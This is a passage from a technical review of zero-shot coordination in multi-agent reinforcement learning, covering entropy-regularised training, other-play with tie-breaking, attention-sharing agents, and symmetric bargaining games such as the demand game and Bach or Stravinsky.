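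Let α be the weight of the entropy bonus, pᵢ the probability of action i, and Qᵢ the expected reward of action i against the partner. Learning stops changing the policy when ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = (Qᵢ − Qⱼ)/α for any two actions i and j. A larger α makes the agent respond less to a difference in reward.

With α = 1.2, one resting point gives the first two actions a probability of about 0.28 each and the third about 0.44. If player 2 begins to favor the first action over the second by one percentage point, the first action earns player 1 about 0.04 more than the second, and by the formula player 1 favors it by about 0.93 points. Player 2's response is smaller again, and the preference shrinks to zero. With α = 1.0, player 1's response is about 1.08 points, so the preference grows until both players have adopted a convention. Forkel and colleagues' experiments also put the threshold for α between 1.0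 and 1.2. Above it, every run ends at the same policy, whose most likely action is the third.

This also explains why the designer needs no list of symmetries. A relabeling doesn't change the game, so it must map each resting point to a resting point. If there is only one, every relabeling must leave it unchanged. Forkel and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists in every cooperative game of this type, assuming that the policy stores a separate number for each action in each situation and that learning follows the exact gradient continuously. An earlier version of the paper extended the theorem to learning from noisy samples in finite steps, but the researchers found a mistake in that part and now state it as a conjecture.

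The bonus also has to apply to each move separately. If agents count the randomness they expect later in the game as part of their reward, a larger bonus can make matters worse. Forkel and colleagues give the example of adding a second round with ten meaningless options that players reach only by earning 2 in the first. Agents would then coordinate on the first or second action to reach a round with more room for randomness.

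In Hanabi, Forkel and colleagues compared a bonus of 0.01 with one of 0.05, or 0.08 for five players:

| Players | Self-play, small bonus | Cross-play, small bonus | Self-play, large bonus | Cross-play, large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With two players, agents from separate runs did almost as well together as with their own training partners, and slightly better than the previous best cross-play score of 24.30. A different network design raised the five-player cross-play score to 23.59. The researchers chose the two-player setting in a sweep and then trained new agents to check it, so the result does not depend on picking lucky runs. Agents trained with different bonuses also cooperated well if both bonuses were large and fairly close in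 size, which helps designers who cannot agree on exact settings.

Scores from different papers are only loosely comparable. With the small bonus, Forkel and colleagues' two-player agents reached 15.45, while the same kind of learner scored 4.02 in the test of expected return symmetries. Some of a method's apparent improvement may come from how carefully its researchers tuned the baseline.

### Where a large bonus fails

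Sometimes the best symmetric policy requires a partner who acts reliably, and heavily randomized training makes partners unreliable. Forkel and colleagues show this with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob guesses which it is. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can send a free "on" or "off" signal, give up 3 points to show Bob the pet, or end the game and earn 1 point. Pairs trained together learn a code for the signal and earn 10, but players from two pairs with opposite codes earn −10 together. Showing the pet earns 7 with any sensible partner, and high-entropy training does find this solution.

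With an 8-point penalty, showing the pet still earns 2 points, which beats ending the game. High-entropy agents end the game anyway because, during training, Bob guesses wrong often enough, even after seeing the pet, that showing it is not worth the penalty for Alice.

The method should also fail in the ten-lever game. Like k-level reasoning, it would train an agent to respond to a nearly random partner, against whom the odd lever earns slightly less than the others. The agent's most likely action would then be to pull one of the levers that pay 1.

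Other-play and high-entropy training both fail if the options stay interchangeable throughout the game. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* tests this with a game in which two players must privately choose the same card from a set of five. Self-play agents always match their training partners but match other agents only by chance. Other-play agents match even their own partners only by chance, and high-entropy training does no better than chance in cross-play at any setting the researchers tried.

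The solution was to let each agent see which part of the scene its partner's network had focused on a moment earlier, and to train the agents to focus on the same card. With other-play added, agents from separate runs matched 82% of the time. Without other-play, cross-play fell back to chance. The comparison with the other agents is unfair because they received no information about what their partner was doing, and without it no symmetric policy can match more than one time in five. Still, it shows that some coordination problems need a signal during play, however well the agents train beforehand.

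### Yokai: the same method in different code

Almost all of these tests compare runs that use the same code and differ only in their random seed, but two firms would each write their own code. Wolski and colleagues examined how much this matters in Yokai, a game recently proposed as an alternative to Hanabi for testing coordination. Players in Yokai try to group face-down cards by color. High-entropy training on its own does poorly there. Forkel and colleagues found that self-play and cross-play scores matched only when the entropy bonus was so large that the agents could no longer learn to play well.

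Wolski and colleagues combined other-play with a standard learner and built 22 versions of the program. The versions differed in details that descriptions of algorithms often omit, such as the type and depth of the network, the starting weights, the learning-rate schedule and the weight given to later rewards. They trained each version eight times, producing 176 policies. They then discarded 11 versions whose average self-play score was below 5, which left agents that could play competently. A firm could apply the same filter alone, because self-play requires no outside partner.

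The other 11 averaged 4.89 in cross-play within a version (95% confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17) and 4.85 across versions (4.75 to 4.94). Wolski and colleagues conclude that, for other-play, comparing seeds is a reasonable substitute for comparing implementations, though they tested only one game.

All 22 versions trained agents to raise the game's own score, but they differed in how the agents learned. In every Hanabi and Overcooked experiment here, the partners share one reward, so when agents from two runs fail together, they have learned different ways to reach the same goal. The steelmaker and the carmaker may have different goals, for example if one trains its agent toward the Nash solution and the other toward the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. None of these cross-play tests pairs agents trained toward different goals.

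## The two-stage lever game: equally good policies that are not relabelings

Two firms can share a goal, know every symmetry of their game, and run other-play correctly, yet still build agents that fail when paired with each other. Treutlein and colleagues showed this with a two-lever, two-round game. They first had to define the task that other-play was meant to solve, because Hu and colleagues had described the "no shared labels" condition only informally.

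### The label-free coordination problem

As with the two car manufacturers, each principal trains on its own randomly relabeled copy of a fully cooperative game and keeps only the policy for its own agent. The formal definition adds an evaluation, which translates the kept policies back into the original game's names, choosing at random if several translations fit. The agents then play together, and every principal receives the reward the agents earn. A principal's strategy is therefore a learning algorithm, and the problem is to find the algorithm that earns the most when every principal uses it.

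With two levers, for example, the steelmaker's copy may pay out when both players pull levers with the same number. In the carmaker's copy, player 2's levers may be numbered the other way round, so that player 1's lever 1 matches player 2's lever 2. An algorithm that always returned "both pull lever 1" would do well on the steelmaker's copy and badly on the carmaker's.

### Repeat or switch

In the two-stage lever game, each player pulls one of two levers. The pair earns 1 point for a match and loses 1 point for a mismatch. Each player then sees which lever the other pulled, and they play a second round under the same rules.

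Partners trained together in self-play can earn the full 2 points by always pulling lever 1. If one of them meets a player from a run that settled on lever 2, the new pair loses 2 points.

The game has only four relabelings: swapping the levers for both players, swapping the players, doing both, and changing nothing. Swapping the levers for just one player would turn matches into misses, so it is not a symmetry. As shown earlier, some best policy under other-play treats equivalent options alike, so we need only consider policies in which both players follow the same rule and neither lever gets special treatment. In the first round, each player then picks either lever with equal probability, and the average payoff is 0.

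In the second round, the players can use what they saw. Suppose they matched, and each now repeats its lever with probability *r*. They match again if both repeat or both switch, so their expected reward is

r² + (1 − r)² − 2r(1 − r) = (2r − 1)².

This reaches its maximum of 1 at both ends, where the players always repeat (*r* = 1) or always switch (*r* = 0).

After a miss, the players have pulled different levers, so they match only if exactly one of them switches. If each repeats with probability *p*, the expected reward is

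2p(1 − p) − p² − (1 − p)² = −(2p − 1)².

The best they can do is toss a coin, which has a value of 0. Treutlein and colleagues' proof gives the value as 0 for every *p*. This slip is harmless because the proof depends only on the value never exceeding 0.

Two policies therefore tie for best under other-play. Both choose at random in the first round and after a miss. After a match, one repeats its choice and the other switches. When both players use the same one of these policies, the expected return is ½ × (1 + 1) + ½ × (−1 + 0) = 0.5. If one player repeats and the other switches, every first-round match is followed by a miss, and the expected return falls to ½ × (1 − 1) + ½ × (−1 + 0) = −0.5.

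| | Player 2 switches after a match | Player 2 repeats after a match |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 repeats after a match | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Player 1 switches after a match | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Two players who pulled levers at random in both rounds would average 0, so a mismatched pair does worse than random play.

### Why no relabeling turns one into the other

The rule "pull the lever you just pulled" doesn't refer to a particular lever. Swapping the levers changes "after matching on lever 1, pull lever 1" into "after matching on lever 2, pull lever 2", which is already part of the same policy. A renaming is one-to-one, so a repeated lever is still repeated and a changed lever is still changed. All four relabelings therefore leave both the repeating policy and the switching policy unchanged, and other-play's random renaming does not lower either policy's payoff.

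Relabeling the levers cannot turn repeating into switching, because a relabeling gives each lever one name for the whole game, and this change would require swapping the levers in the second round only. In 1988, the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a general method for choosing among a game's equilibria. Their symmetries allow a separate renaming in each round, so with two levers, repeating and switching would be the same convention under different names.

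Treutlein and colleagues show the drawback of this looser definition with a ten-lever version of the game. After a match, the players can reliably coordinate only by repeating, because a player who wants to switch has nine other levers to choose from. Other-play finds the repeating policy, and no other policy ties with it. If the names could change between rounds, players who respect every symmetry would have to ignore their match and pull at random again. By the same arithmetic as before, that would lower their expected score over the two rounds from −0.7 to −1.6. The looser definition thus rules out coordination that strangers could achieve, while the stricter one leaves ties. Treutlein and colleagues leave open whether a definition in between could avoid both problems.

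### What the tie does to other-play

The repeating and switching policies both maximize other-play's objective, so an algorithm that returns the repeating policy with probability *a*, and the switching policy otherwise, satisfies other-play's requirements. Two principals who use it will disagree with probability 2a(1 − a), so their expected reward is 0.5 − 2a(1 − a), which is 0 if both policies are equally likely. Treutlein and colleagues prove that any algorithm with some chance of returning each policy is a valid form of other-play but does not solve the label-free coordination problem.

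Agreeing on a random seed for training does not help, because the two firms train on differently labeled copies of the game. Changing the labels changes the data the algorithm learns from, much as a new seed would, so the same code with the same seed can learn to repeat on one copy and to switch on another.

A large entropy bonus does not settle whether the players repeat or switch after a match either. The two choices differ in expected reward by 2(2r − 1). By the formula that Forkel and colleagues use for their three-action game, learning stops where ln(r/(1 − r)) = 2(2r − 1)/α. If the bonus weight α is above 1, the only solution is *r* = ½, and the players make no use of their match. If it is below 1, there are also solutions near 0 and near 1, and early noise determines which one a run reaches. Treutlein and colleagues trained their agents with a weight of 0.5, the largest of the four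 values they tried (1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05) at which training still quickly reached a nearly optimal policy.

They suspect that ties also explain part of the gap of more than 8 points between other-play's self-play and cross-play scores in Hanabi. The rival conventions about which card a color hint refers to would fit this explanation if agents using them score about equally well with their own partners.

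### Other-play with tie-breaking

Treutlein and colleagues' remedy is a tie-breaking function that scores each policy. At least one of the policies that are best under other-play must attain the highest score. Two policies may share a score only if they behave identically once the relabelings have been averaged out. A policy must also get the same score in every relabeled copy of the game. Each principal then trains several policies with other-play and keeps the one with the highest score.

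In the two-stage lever game, the function could favor the policy whose actions are more strongly correlated, which is the repeating one. Treutlein and colleagues wanted a method that would work without studying each game first, so they used a neural network with random weights:

1. A candidate policy plays 2,048 games, with a random relabeling for each player as in other-play.
2. A program rewrites the record of each game without labels. The first lever to appear becomes 0 and the next new one becomes 1. A player who matches on lever 2 and pulls it again gets the record 0, 0, while one who then moves to lever 1 gets 0, 1.
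3. The network turns each record into a number. Nobody trains this network, and every principal builds it from the same random seed.
4. The policy's score is the average of these numbers, taken over both ways of numbering the two players.

Unlike sharing a training seed, sharing this seed works, because the network receives only records without labels. Its scores are arbitrary, like the results of coin tosses that the firms made in advance for every game their agents might play.

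Treutlein and colleagues prove that other-play with tie-breaking solves the label-free coordination problem. The principals then earn as much as the best policy under other-play, which is 0.5 in the two-stage lever game. If all principals use this method, none can gain by being the only one to switch to another algorithm. This restores Hu and colleagues' claim about the best joint rule, but only for firms that have agreed on both other-play and a tie-break.

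### The experiment with 320 policies

To test the method, Treutlein and colleagues trained 320 policies on the two-stage lever game, each from its own random seed, and divided them into ten groups of 32. Each group stood for one principal, who scored between 1 and 32 of its policies and kept the best. The researchers then paired agents from different groups and repeated the procedure with 20 random networks.

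They did the same for an asymmetric lever game with three levers and three rounds. In the first two rounds, a match on lever 1 or lever 2 earns 1 point, and anything else loses 1 point. In the third round, the pair earns 1 point if player 1 pulls lever 3. This extra task makes the players distinguishable, so swapping them is no longer a symmetry.

| Policies to choose from | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
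|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-play, two-stage game | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cross-play, asymmetric game | 0.90 | 1.23 | 1.75 | 1.90 | 1.96 | 1.97 |

With one policy per principal, the method is plain other-play. About 51% of the policies in the two-stage game were of one type and 49% were of the other, so agents of different types scored close to 0.

The method fails only when a principal trains only policies of the lower-scoring type. With two policies the chance of this is 1 in 4, and the formula above predicts a cross-play score of 0.125, close to the measured 0.14. With four policies the chance is 1 in 16 and the prediction is 0.38, so the measured 0.48 was somewhat lucky. With eight policies the chance is only 1 in 256.

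### An objection to the problem itself

Treutlein and colleagues do not regard this solution as a good answer to zero-shot coordination. The field was meant to keep agents from relying on arbitrary agreements made in advance, and a shared random network is such an agreement. Only 4 of the 20 networks scored the repeating policy higher. With the other 16, two firms' agents would coordinate perfectly by switching away from the lever they had just matched on. Treutlein and colleagues consider repeating the reasonable policy, and a human partner would probably expect it too.

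Under other-play, the best policies in the asymmetric lever game fix in advance which player will change levers after a miss. The players have different roles, so no relabeling exchanges them, and shuffling the labels rules out neither choice. Treutlein and colleagues think all of these tied policies are wrong because they see no good reason to pick either player. They would rather have both players toss a coin after a miss. But the coin-toss policy is worth 1.5 points and the tied policies are worth 2, so no optimal solution to the label-free coordination problem can return it. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the problem itself needs changing.

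In their revised version, principals can agree on high-level ideas for a learning algorithm but cannot share random seeds, parameters or code. Each writes its own program and trains an agent on a randomly drawn game. "Prefer the simpler policy" could count as a high-level idea, but the weights of a particular random network could not. Treutlein and colleagues concede that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague and offer no formal definition.

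Tie-breaking remains useful where firms can make arbitrary agreements. Treutlein and colleagues mention a central authority that recommends one tie-breaking function to everyone. An industry body could do this for the steelmaker and the carmaker, and neither firm would have to show the other its training code.

### A game with no good symmetric policy

A tie-break can help in the lever game, where two good policies respect every symmetry. It would not help in the Card Alignment Game, the five-card matching game in which both other-play and high-entropy training failed, because no policy that respects every symmetry beats chance there.

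In the game that *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* describes, each agent points at cards for seven steps and then makes its private choice. Neither agent sees where the other points, so the pointing cannot single out a card for both of them. In the two-stage lever game, the first round can single out levers for both players, because both see which levers they pulled.

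The paper's method, MATE, provides the missing information by sharing attention maps, which show how heavily a network weighs each part of an image when it chooses an action. At every step, each agent receives its partner's previous map as an extra layer of its own image. Other-play shuffles the positions and colors of the cards separately for each agent, so the simulator first translates the map into the receiver's arrangement.

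The method also encourages agents to look at the cards. During training, a detector marks the objects that matter, and the program adds up how much attention each agent gives to each one. An extra training term rewards an agent for attending to the card its partner will attend to next, with less weight on cards the partner reaches later. This lets two agents settle on one card over several steps, much as two people might by following each other's gaze.

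Over 48 training runs, MATE agents matched 87% of the time with their own training partners, only slightly more often than with agents from other runs. Removing either the partner's map or the extra training term reduced matching to chance level. An older method that rewards agents for similar attention, without tying it to objects, gave perfect matching in self-play but only chance-level matching in cross-play, because agents trained together could learn to look at the same arbitrary spot.

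MATE's advantage was smaller in larger games. In a foraging task, two agents had 50 steps to collect eight apples, each of which needed both agents. MATE scored 0.446 in cross-play, compared with 0.229 for ordinary self-play. In the Overcooked V2 kitchen where only one agent knows the recipe, MATE scored 132.2 in cross-play, about 15 points more than other-play alone. The agents' fields of view overlapped in only about 262 of the 400 steps in that kitchen, which limited how often they could use each other's attention.

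The method needs an object detector during training, and each agent must reveal its attention maps in a form the other can read. Firms that write their own code would have to agree on a format for the maps, which looks much like the implementation details that Treutlein and colleagues' revised problem rules out. The researchers tested the method only with AI partners and varied only the random seed, so every pair shared one network design.

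### Why both firms can accept the tie-break

In the two-stage lever game, each firm earns 0.5 whether both agents repeat or both switch, so neither firm has a reason to prefer one policy. The firms do worse only if their agents mismatch. A random network can therefore choose the policy without harming anyone, and once one firm has adopted the network, the other does best by adopting it too.

That depends on the shared reward. Treutlein and colleagues note that choosing among equilibria becomes harder when the players prefer different ones. If a random network determined whether the seller got 60 or 40, the two firms would disagree about which random seed to use.

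## Bargainers in identical positions: when other-play settles the split

Two firms in identical positions need not fight over whether to split 60–40 or 40–60. Swapping the firms leaves the game unchanged, so other-play can treat the choice between the two splits as an arbitrary matter of naming. To do this, the 2020 version of other-play must include player swaps in its list of relabelings, and its objective must allow for agents whose rewards conflict.

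### An objective for agents with separate rewards

Hu and colleagues average one shared return over random relabelings. *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* replaces this with a separate objective for each agent:

J_OPⁱ(π) = the average over φ¹, …, φⁿ of Jⁱ(φ¹(π¹), …, φⁿ(πⁿ))

Here n is the number of agents, π is the list of their policies, and Jⁱ is agent i's expected return. Each agent draws its own relabeling φ independently. If all the agents have the same reward, this is the same as the original objective.

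When bargainers have separate rewards, there is no single return to maximize. Training can at most find a Nash equilibrium, and some equilibria may be worse than others for everyone.

### The consensus game

The paper uses this objective in a game about opinions. Before each episode, the simulator picks a hidden truth, 0 or 1, with equal probability. Up to 1,000 agents are connected in a social network, and some or all of them receive a noisy private signal of the truth. For 20 steps, each agent sees its neighbors' previous guesses, then guesses 0, guesses 1 or waits.

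An agent's reward at each step is αT + (1 − α)C. The truth term T is 0.1 for a correct guess, −0.2 for a wrong one and 0 for waiting. The conformity term C is 0 for waiting. For a guess, it is an average over the agent's neighbors, where each neighbor that makes the same guess counts as 0.1 and each that does not counts as −0.2. At α = 1 the reward depends only on the truth, and at α = 0 only on agreement with neighbors.

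Swapping 0 and 1 leaves this game unchanged if the swap also flips the truth and the private signals, so that a signal of 0.8 becomes 0.2. At the start of each episode, the program randomly decides for each agent whether to apply the swap. Without other-play, a fairly conformist population on a network of members of the US Congress learned to guess 0 whatever its signals were. The agents earned the conformity reward but were right only half the time.

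Other-play prevented this, as long as the random swaps continued after training. Agents trained with the swaps but tested without them again all converged on 0. Their policies had learned to choose 0 for every first guess and relied on the program's swaps for randomness. A firm that trains a bargaining agent this way would therefore have to keep the random swaps in the deployed product or check that the policy randomizes by itself.

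Even with the swaps, agents could still form rival conventions at α = 0. The truth doesn't affect the reward there, but the agents' private signals still tend to agree, so agents could coordinate by guessing what their signals suggested or by guessing the opposite. Both conventions earn the same reward, and neither changes when 0 and 1 are swapped, because the swap also flips the signals. This is the same kind of tie as repeating or switching in the two-stage lever game. The researchers avoided it by giving the agents no private signals at α = 0.

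They also tested whether the trained agents had reached an equilibrium. They froze a population, retrained one randomly chosen agent from scratch against it, and repeated this for three agents. For large α, the retrained agents improved their returns by up to 20% on average, so the populations had not fully reached equilibrium. The conflict in this game is milder than in bargaining, because an agent does not gain by leaving its neighbors with less.

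### An even pie

Suppose two agents play the demand game with a pie of 100 that both value alike. Treutlein and colleagues' version of other-play can exchange the players, but it assumes a shared reward, so let both firms first train on the sum of the two payoffs. The convention is that player 1 asks for 60 and player 2 for 40. Each player now randomly follows either its own part of the convention or the other player's part:

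| Player 1 follows | Player 2 follows | Demands | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| its own part | its own part | 60 and 40 | 100 |
| its own part | player 1's part | 60 and 60 | 0 |
| player 2's part | its own part | 40 and 40 | 80 |
| player 2's part | player 1's part | 40 and 60 | 100 |

The 60–40 split averages (100 + 0 + 80 + 100)/4 = 70. With the even split, both players ask for 50 even when they are exchanged, so the total is always 100. An uneven split whose larger share is *x* averages 100 − *x*/2, so a 51–49 split scores only 74.5.

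No other policy does as well as the even split. After the random exchange, both players draw their demands independently from the same distribution. If a demand *x* has a positive chance of coming up, both players will sometimes demand *x* at the same time, which yields the full 100 only if *x* is 50. The best policy is therefore unique, as Hu and colleagues' proof for shared rewards requires.

The exchange is essential because without it, as in the version Hu and colleagues introduced, the 60–40 convention keeps its full score of 100. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* still defines symmetries without the exchange.

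Exchanging the players must also be an exact symmetry. Suppose each slice is worth 1% more to the buyer than to the seller. Exchanging the players now changes the payoffs, so other-play no longer averages over the exchange. Training on the total payoff then favors giving the buyer everything, for a total of 101. This small difference in the players' positions moves the best policy from an even split to the most lopsided one.

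*Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) discusses a game where two players try to choose the same color. Matching on red gives each player 10, while matching on one of the three other colors gives each 11.9, 12 or 12.1. Those three are not exactly interchangeable, but the paper cites the game theorist van Damme's argument that slight uncertainty about the payoffs may be reason enough for both players to pick red. It leaves a general treatment of approximate symmetries to future work.

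### When each agent maximizes its own share

In the even pie, each firm also expects exactly half the total, because both players draw their demands from the same distribution. A firm that cared only about its own profit but had to choose one policy for both sides would therefore also choose the even split. Under the objective for separate rewards, the firms' interests differ because each agent can change its demand while the other's stays fixed.

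With the exchange added to that objective, asking for 50 is still an equilibrium. If the partner asks for 50, a higher demand earns nothing and a lower one earns less than 50. But there are others. Suppose the partner asks for 60 with probability 1/3 and for 40 otherwise:

- Asking for 40 always leads to a deal and earns 40.
- Asking for 60 leads to a deal only when the partner asks for 40, so it earns 60 × 2/3 = 40.
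- Asking for 50 also succeeds only against a demand of 40, and earns 50 × 2/3, or about 33.
- Asking for more than 60 earns nothing, and any other demand earns less than 40.

When both players use the mixture, neither can earn more by changing strategy, so they are in equilibrium. Swapping the players makes no difference because they behave identically, so other-play does not penalize the mixture. Each player earns 40, although both would earn 50 from the even split. An agent that occasionally asks for 50 earns less when it does, so trial and error will not lead it to the even split.

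The same construction works for any pair of demands that add up to 100. The high demand has to be just frequent enough that both demands earn the same.

| High and low demand | Chance of the high demand | Each player earns | Chance of no deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 and 49 | 4% | 49 | 0.2% |
| 60 and 40 | 33% | 40 | 11% |
| 75 and 25 | 67% | 25 | 44% |
| 90 and 10 | 89% | 10 | 79% |

Training on the total reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. If each player asks for 60 one time in six and for 40 otherwise, the total averages about 83, and small changes to the mixture only lower it, so a learner that improves in small steps could stop there. But the even split scores 100, so a designer who trains several policies and keeps the best would find it as long as one run reached it. Designers who train each agent on its own share can also select the best of several policies. When both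 players behave identically, they earn the same, so the two firms will rank the policies in the same order. Each firm would keep a policy worth 50 over one worth 40, without having to agree on a random tie-break.

### Learning what everyone should do

Another method restricts learning to outcomes in which everyone does the same thing. *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) builds on the economist Roemer's idea of a Kantian equilibrium, in which each player takes the action it would want all players to take. Each agent keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each state. After every step, it finds out whether all the agents chose the same action, and it updates its table only if they did. The values therefore come to estimate what each action is worth when everyone takes it.

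In the even pie, a common demand of *x* gives each player *x* if *x* is at most 50 and nothing otherwise, so the only best common demand is 50. Bharadwaj and colleagues prove that in symmetric games the agents' tables all converge to the same values, and that if each state has a single best common action, the agents eventually all prefer it. Kant-Q should therefore learn the even split, as long as the agents keep trying every common demand.

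This may take a long time if the agents explore independently. If each explores on half of its moves, choosing among 101 demands at random, they will simultaneously try a particular demand that neither currently favors only about once in 40,000 rounds. Bharadwaj and colleagues solve this by giving the agents the same random seed for exploration, so that they always try the same action. A firm that simulates both sides could do this without involving the other firm.

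One test of the method used a simulated fishery, where agents ask for catches from a shared lake each month and the remaining fish then multiply. Five Kant-Q agents with a shared seed kept the fish population alive for all 12 months and caught 120 tons each, as much as the exact solution allows. Agents trained by ordinary Q-learning on the team's average reward came close at their best setting, averaging 113 tons, but they split the catch unequally, scoring 0.70 on a scale where 1 means equal catches. The average reward taught them how much to take as a group but not how to divide it.

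With separate seeds, the Kant-Q agents rarely chose the same catch and so rarely learned anything. Their lake lasted 5.4 months on average, and each agent caught 50 tons. Bharadwaj and colleagues also point out that Kant-Q does not detect or punish a partner that uses another method. If the partner always asked for 90, a Kant-Q agent would learn only that it yields nothing when both ask for 90. It would never update its values for other demands, so its choice among them would depend on the random numbers it started with.

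### Bach or Stravinsky

Some agreements cannot be split evenly the way a pie can. In the game Bach or Stravinsky, two players each choose a concert without talking. If both choose Bach, player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets 2. If both choose Stravinsky, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 3. If they choose different concerts, both get nothing.

Stastny and colleagues use this version as their example of a symmetric bargaining problem, in contrast to an asymmetric one in which the two agreements differ in substance. Swapping only the players or only the concerts changes the game, because player 1 would then prefer Stravinsky. Swapping both leaves it unchanged. Tewolde and colleagues use a definition of symmetry from Nash that allows such combined swaps, as long as each player's payoffs move with that player to the new position.

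Under this symmetry, the two players must go to their own favorite concerts with the same probability, *q*. They meet only if one goes to its favorite and the other gives way, which happens with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), at most one half. Each meeting is worth 5 in total, so the expected total is at most 2.5, compared with 5 for two players who have settled on the same concert.

Reaching 2.5 requires *q* = ½, so both players have to choose at random. If both always insist or both always give way, they end up at different concerts. But *q* does not stay at ½ if each agent maximizes its own return. Against a partner that chooses at random, insisting earns 1.5 and giving way earns 1, so both agents start to insist more often. They stop at *q* = 0.6, where the two choices earn the same and the total is 2.4.

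Self-play agents from separate runs do no worse on average than other-play agents. If each run settles on Bach or Stravinsky with equal probability, half of the pairs from different runs match, and the expected total is again 2.5. Other-play therefore does not improve coordination in a single round. But its training score of 2.5 accurately predicts the average total with a partner from another run, whereas self-play's score of 5 overstates it.

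Other-play helps more if each firm would otherwise train its agent toward the firm's favorite outcome, because the two agents would then always insist and earn nothing. Tewolde and colleagues give a harsher example with the game of Chicken, in which each player either yields or pushes ahead. If both yield, each gets 0. If only one pushes, it gets 1 and the other gets −1. If both push, each gets −10. In the equilibrium that treats the players alike, each yields with probability 0.9 and loses 0.1 on average. (The paper gives this payoff as 0.1, but it should be −0.1.) If each player instead picks the equilibrium that is best for itself, both push and lose 10.

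### Why a public coin does not help in a single round

Two people who cannot agree on a concert might toss a coin, with heads for Bach and tails for Stravinsky. They then always attend the same concert, and each has an expected payoff of 2.5. Stastny and colleagues call a fair coin that both players can see the most reasonable way to coordinate in this game. The rule is also self-enforcing, because a player who goes against the coin ends up at a concert alone.

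Under other-play, however, adding the coin to the game makes no difference when both players see the result *c* before choosing and the coin does not affect the payoffs.

1. Exchanging the players and the concerts, and leaving the coin alone, is still a symmetry, because the coin has no effect on what anyone earns.
2. Averaging over the relabelings therefore makes both players equally likely to go to their own favorites after any given result. Call this probability *q*(*c*).
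3. Each player draws its relabeling independently, so once the result is known, the two choices are independent of each other.
4. After the result *c*, the players meet with probability 2*q*(*c*)(1 − *q*(*c*)), which is at most one half.
5. This is true for every result, so it is also true on average. The expected total is at most 2.5, as it was without the coin.

The proof holds for a coin with any number of sides, fair or not. The players can all see the result but have no shared rule for interpreting it. "Heads means Bach" and "heads means Stravinsky" are relabelings of each other, so two firms that train their agents separately have no reason to choose the same one.

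Tewolde and colleagues note that players with a coordination device can earn the full payoff and still respect the symmetries. This is consistent with the proof because the device they have in mind picks one of the good outcomes at random and makes each player's part in it clear, so the players do not need to interpret a signal. Announcing "Bach" works this way if both players know which concert it refers to, but announcing "heads" does not, because the players would still have to interpret it.

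A public coin therefore helps if the firms agree beforehand on what it means. An industry body could publish the rule that heads selects the seller's favorite outcome. Neither firm has a reason to object, because each expects 2.5 whether heads favors the seller or the buyer. The buyer would have a reason to object if the body awarded every dispute to the seller.

### Repeated play

Firms that deal with each other more than once do not need the agreement. Tewolde and colleagues describe a strategy for two players who want to choose the same color and can see each other's past choices. In the first round, each player picks at random among the equally good colors. If they match, both repeat their choice. If not, each repeats its own color or copies the other's, with equal probability.

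In Bach or Stravinsky, this gives the players an even chance of meeting in each round until they first meet, so on average they miss less than one round. Over ten rounds, they can expect a total of about 45 out of 50, compared with at most 25 if they treated each round separately. Their first meeting can coordinate later rounds, as a coin with an agreed meaning would, because both players saw which concert they attended.

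The players then need a convention for later rounds. If they keep going to the same concert, the player who prefers it gets 3 in every round. If they alternate between the concerts, each averages 2.5. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) examines a game with the same payoffs in which the players must choose different actions to earn anything. Renaming one player's actions turns this game into Bach or Stravinsky. The paper identifies taking turns as the outcome of repeated play that is both efficient and fair.

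That version also shows why Kant-Q would fail here. Both players earn nothing whenever they take the same action, so a method that picks the best action for everyone to take can't produce turn-taking. Bharadwaj and colleagues say the main open problem for their approach is extending it from common actions to common policies.

Other-play does not choose between staying, where a player always returns to the concert where the two first met, and alternating between concerts. Both give the players a total of 5 per round after the first meeting, and before the first round each player expects the same payoff from either one. If one player stays and the other alternates, they meet only every second round. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) reports a mismatch of this kind. People who play such games repeatedly tend to alternate, but GPT-4 kept choosing its own preferred option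 even with a partner that took turns.

A shared tie-break, like the random network in the two-stage lever game, could settle this without favoring either firm. Neither firm can know before the first meeting whether staying would benefit it. If firms care about how the gains are shared within each relationship, as well as their expected value, they have a reason to choose alternation without a tie-break.

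### What the fairness rules recommend

The even pie and Bach or Stravinsky are both symmetric bargaining problems, so any rule that satisfies the symmetry axiom gives the two players equal payoffs. If the rule is also efficient, it gives each player 50 in the even pie and 2.5 in Bach or Stravinsky. The players can reach 2.5 each by flipping a coin if they agree on which outcome each side stands for.

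The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules all give these payoffs. The utilitarian rule ranks them equal to every other efficient outcome, because all efficient outcomes in either game have the same total. Stastny and colleagues claim more broadly that every impartial welfare function selects the fair coin in symmetric games. This is slightly too strong, because a function that scores an outcome by the larger of the two expected payoffs is impartial but ranks a certain (3, 2) above a coin toss worth 2.5 to each player.

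When bargainers are in identical positions, the fairness rules that firms are likely to choose all recommend an equal split. A seller trained toward the Nash solution and a buyer trained toward the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would each ask for half, and they would reach a deal. Firms can still fail to coordinate, because a learning algorithm may settle on an unequal convention even when every rule recommends an equal one. Stastny and colleagues expect that LOLA, an algorithm in which each agent takes into account how its moves will change what its partner learns, would miscoordinate without modification even in the symmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky.

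Other-play with player exchange can prevent that failure in the even pie because it makes the equal split the only best policy. It does this by imposing the symmetry axiom, which the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both satisfy, so this result does not favor either rule.

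## A pie valued unequally: Nash against Kalai–Smorodinsky

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both recommend an equal split when two bargainers are in identical positions. A small change to the demand game puts the bargainers in different positions, and the rules then recommend different splits.

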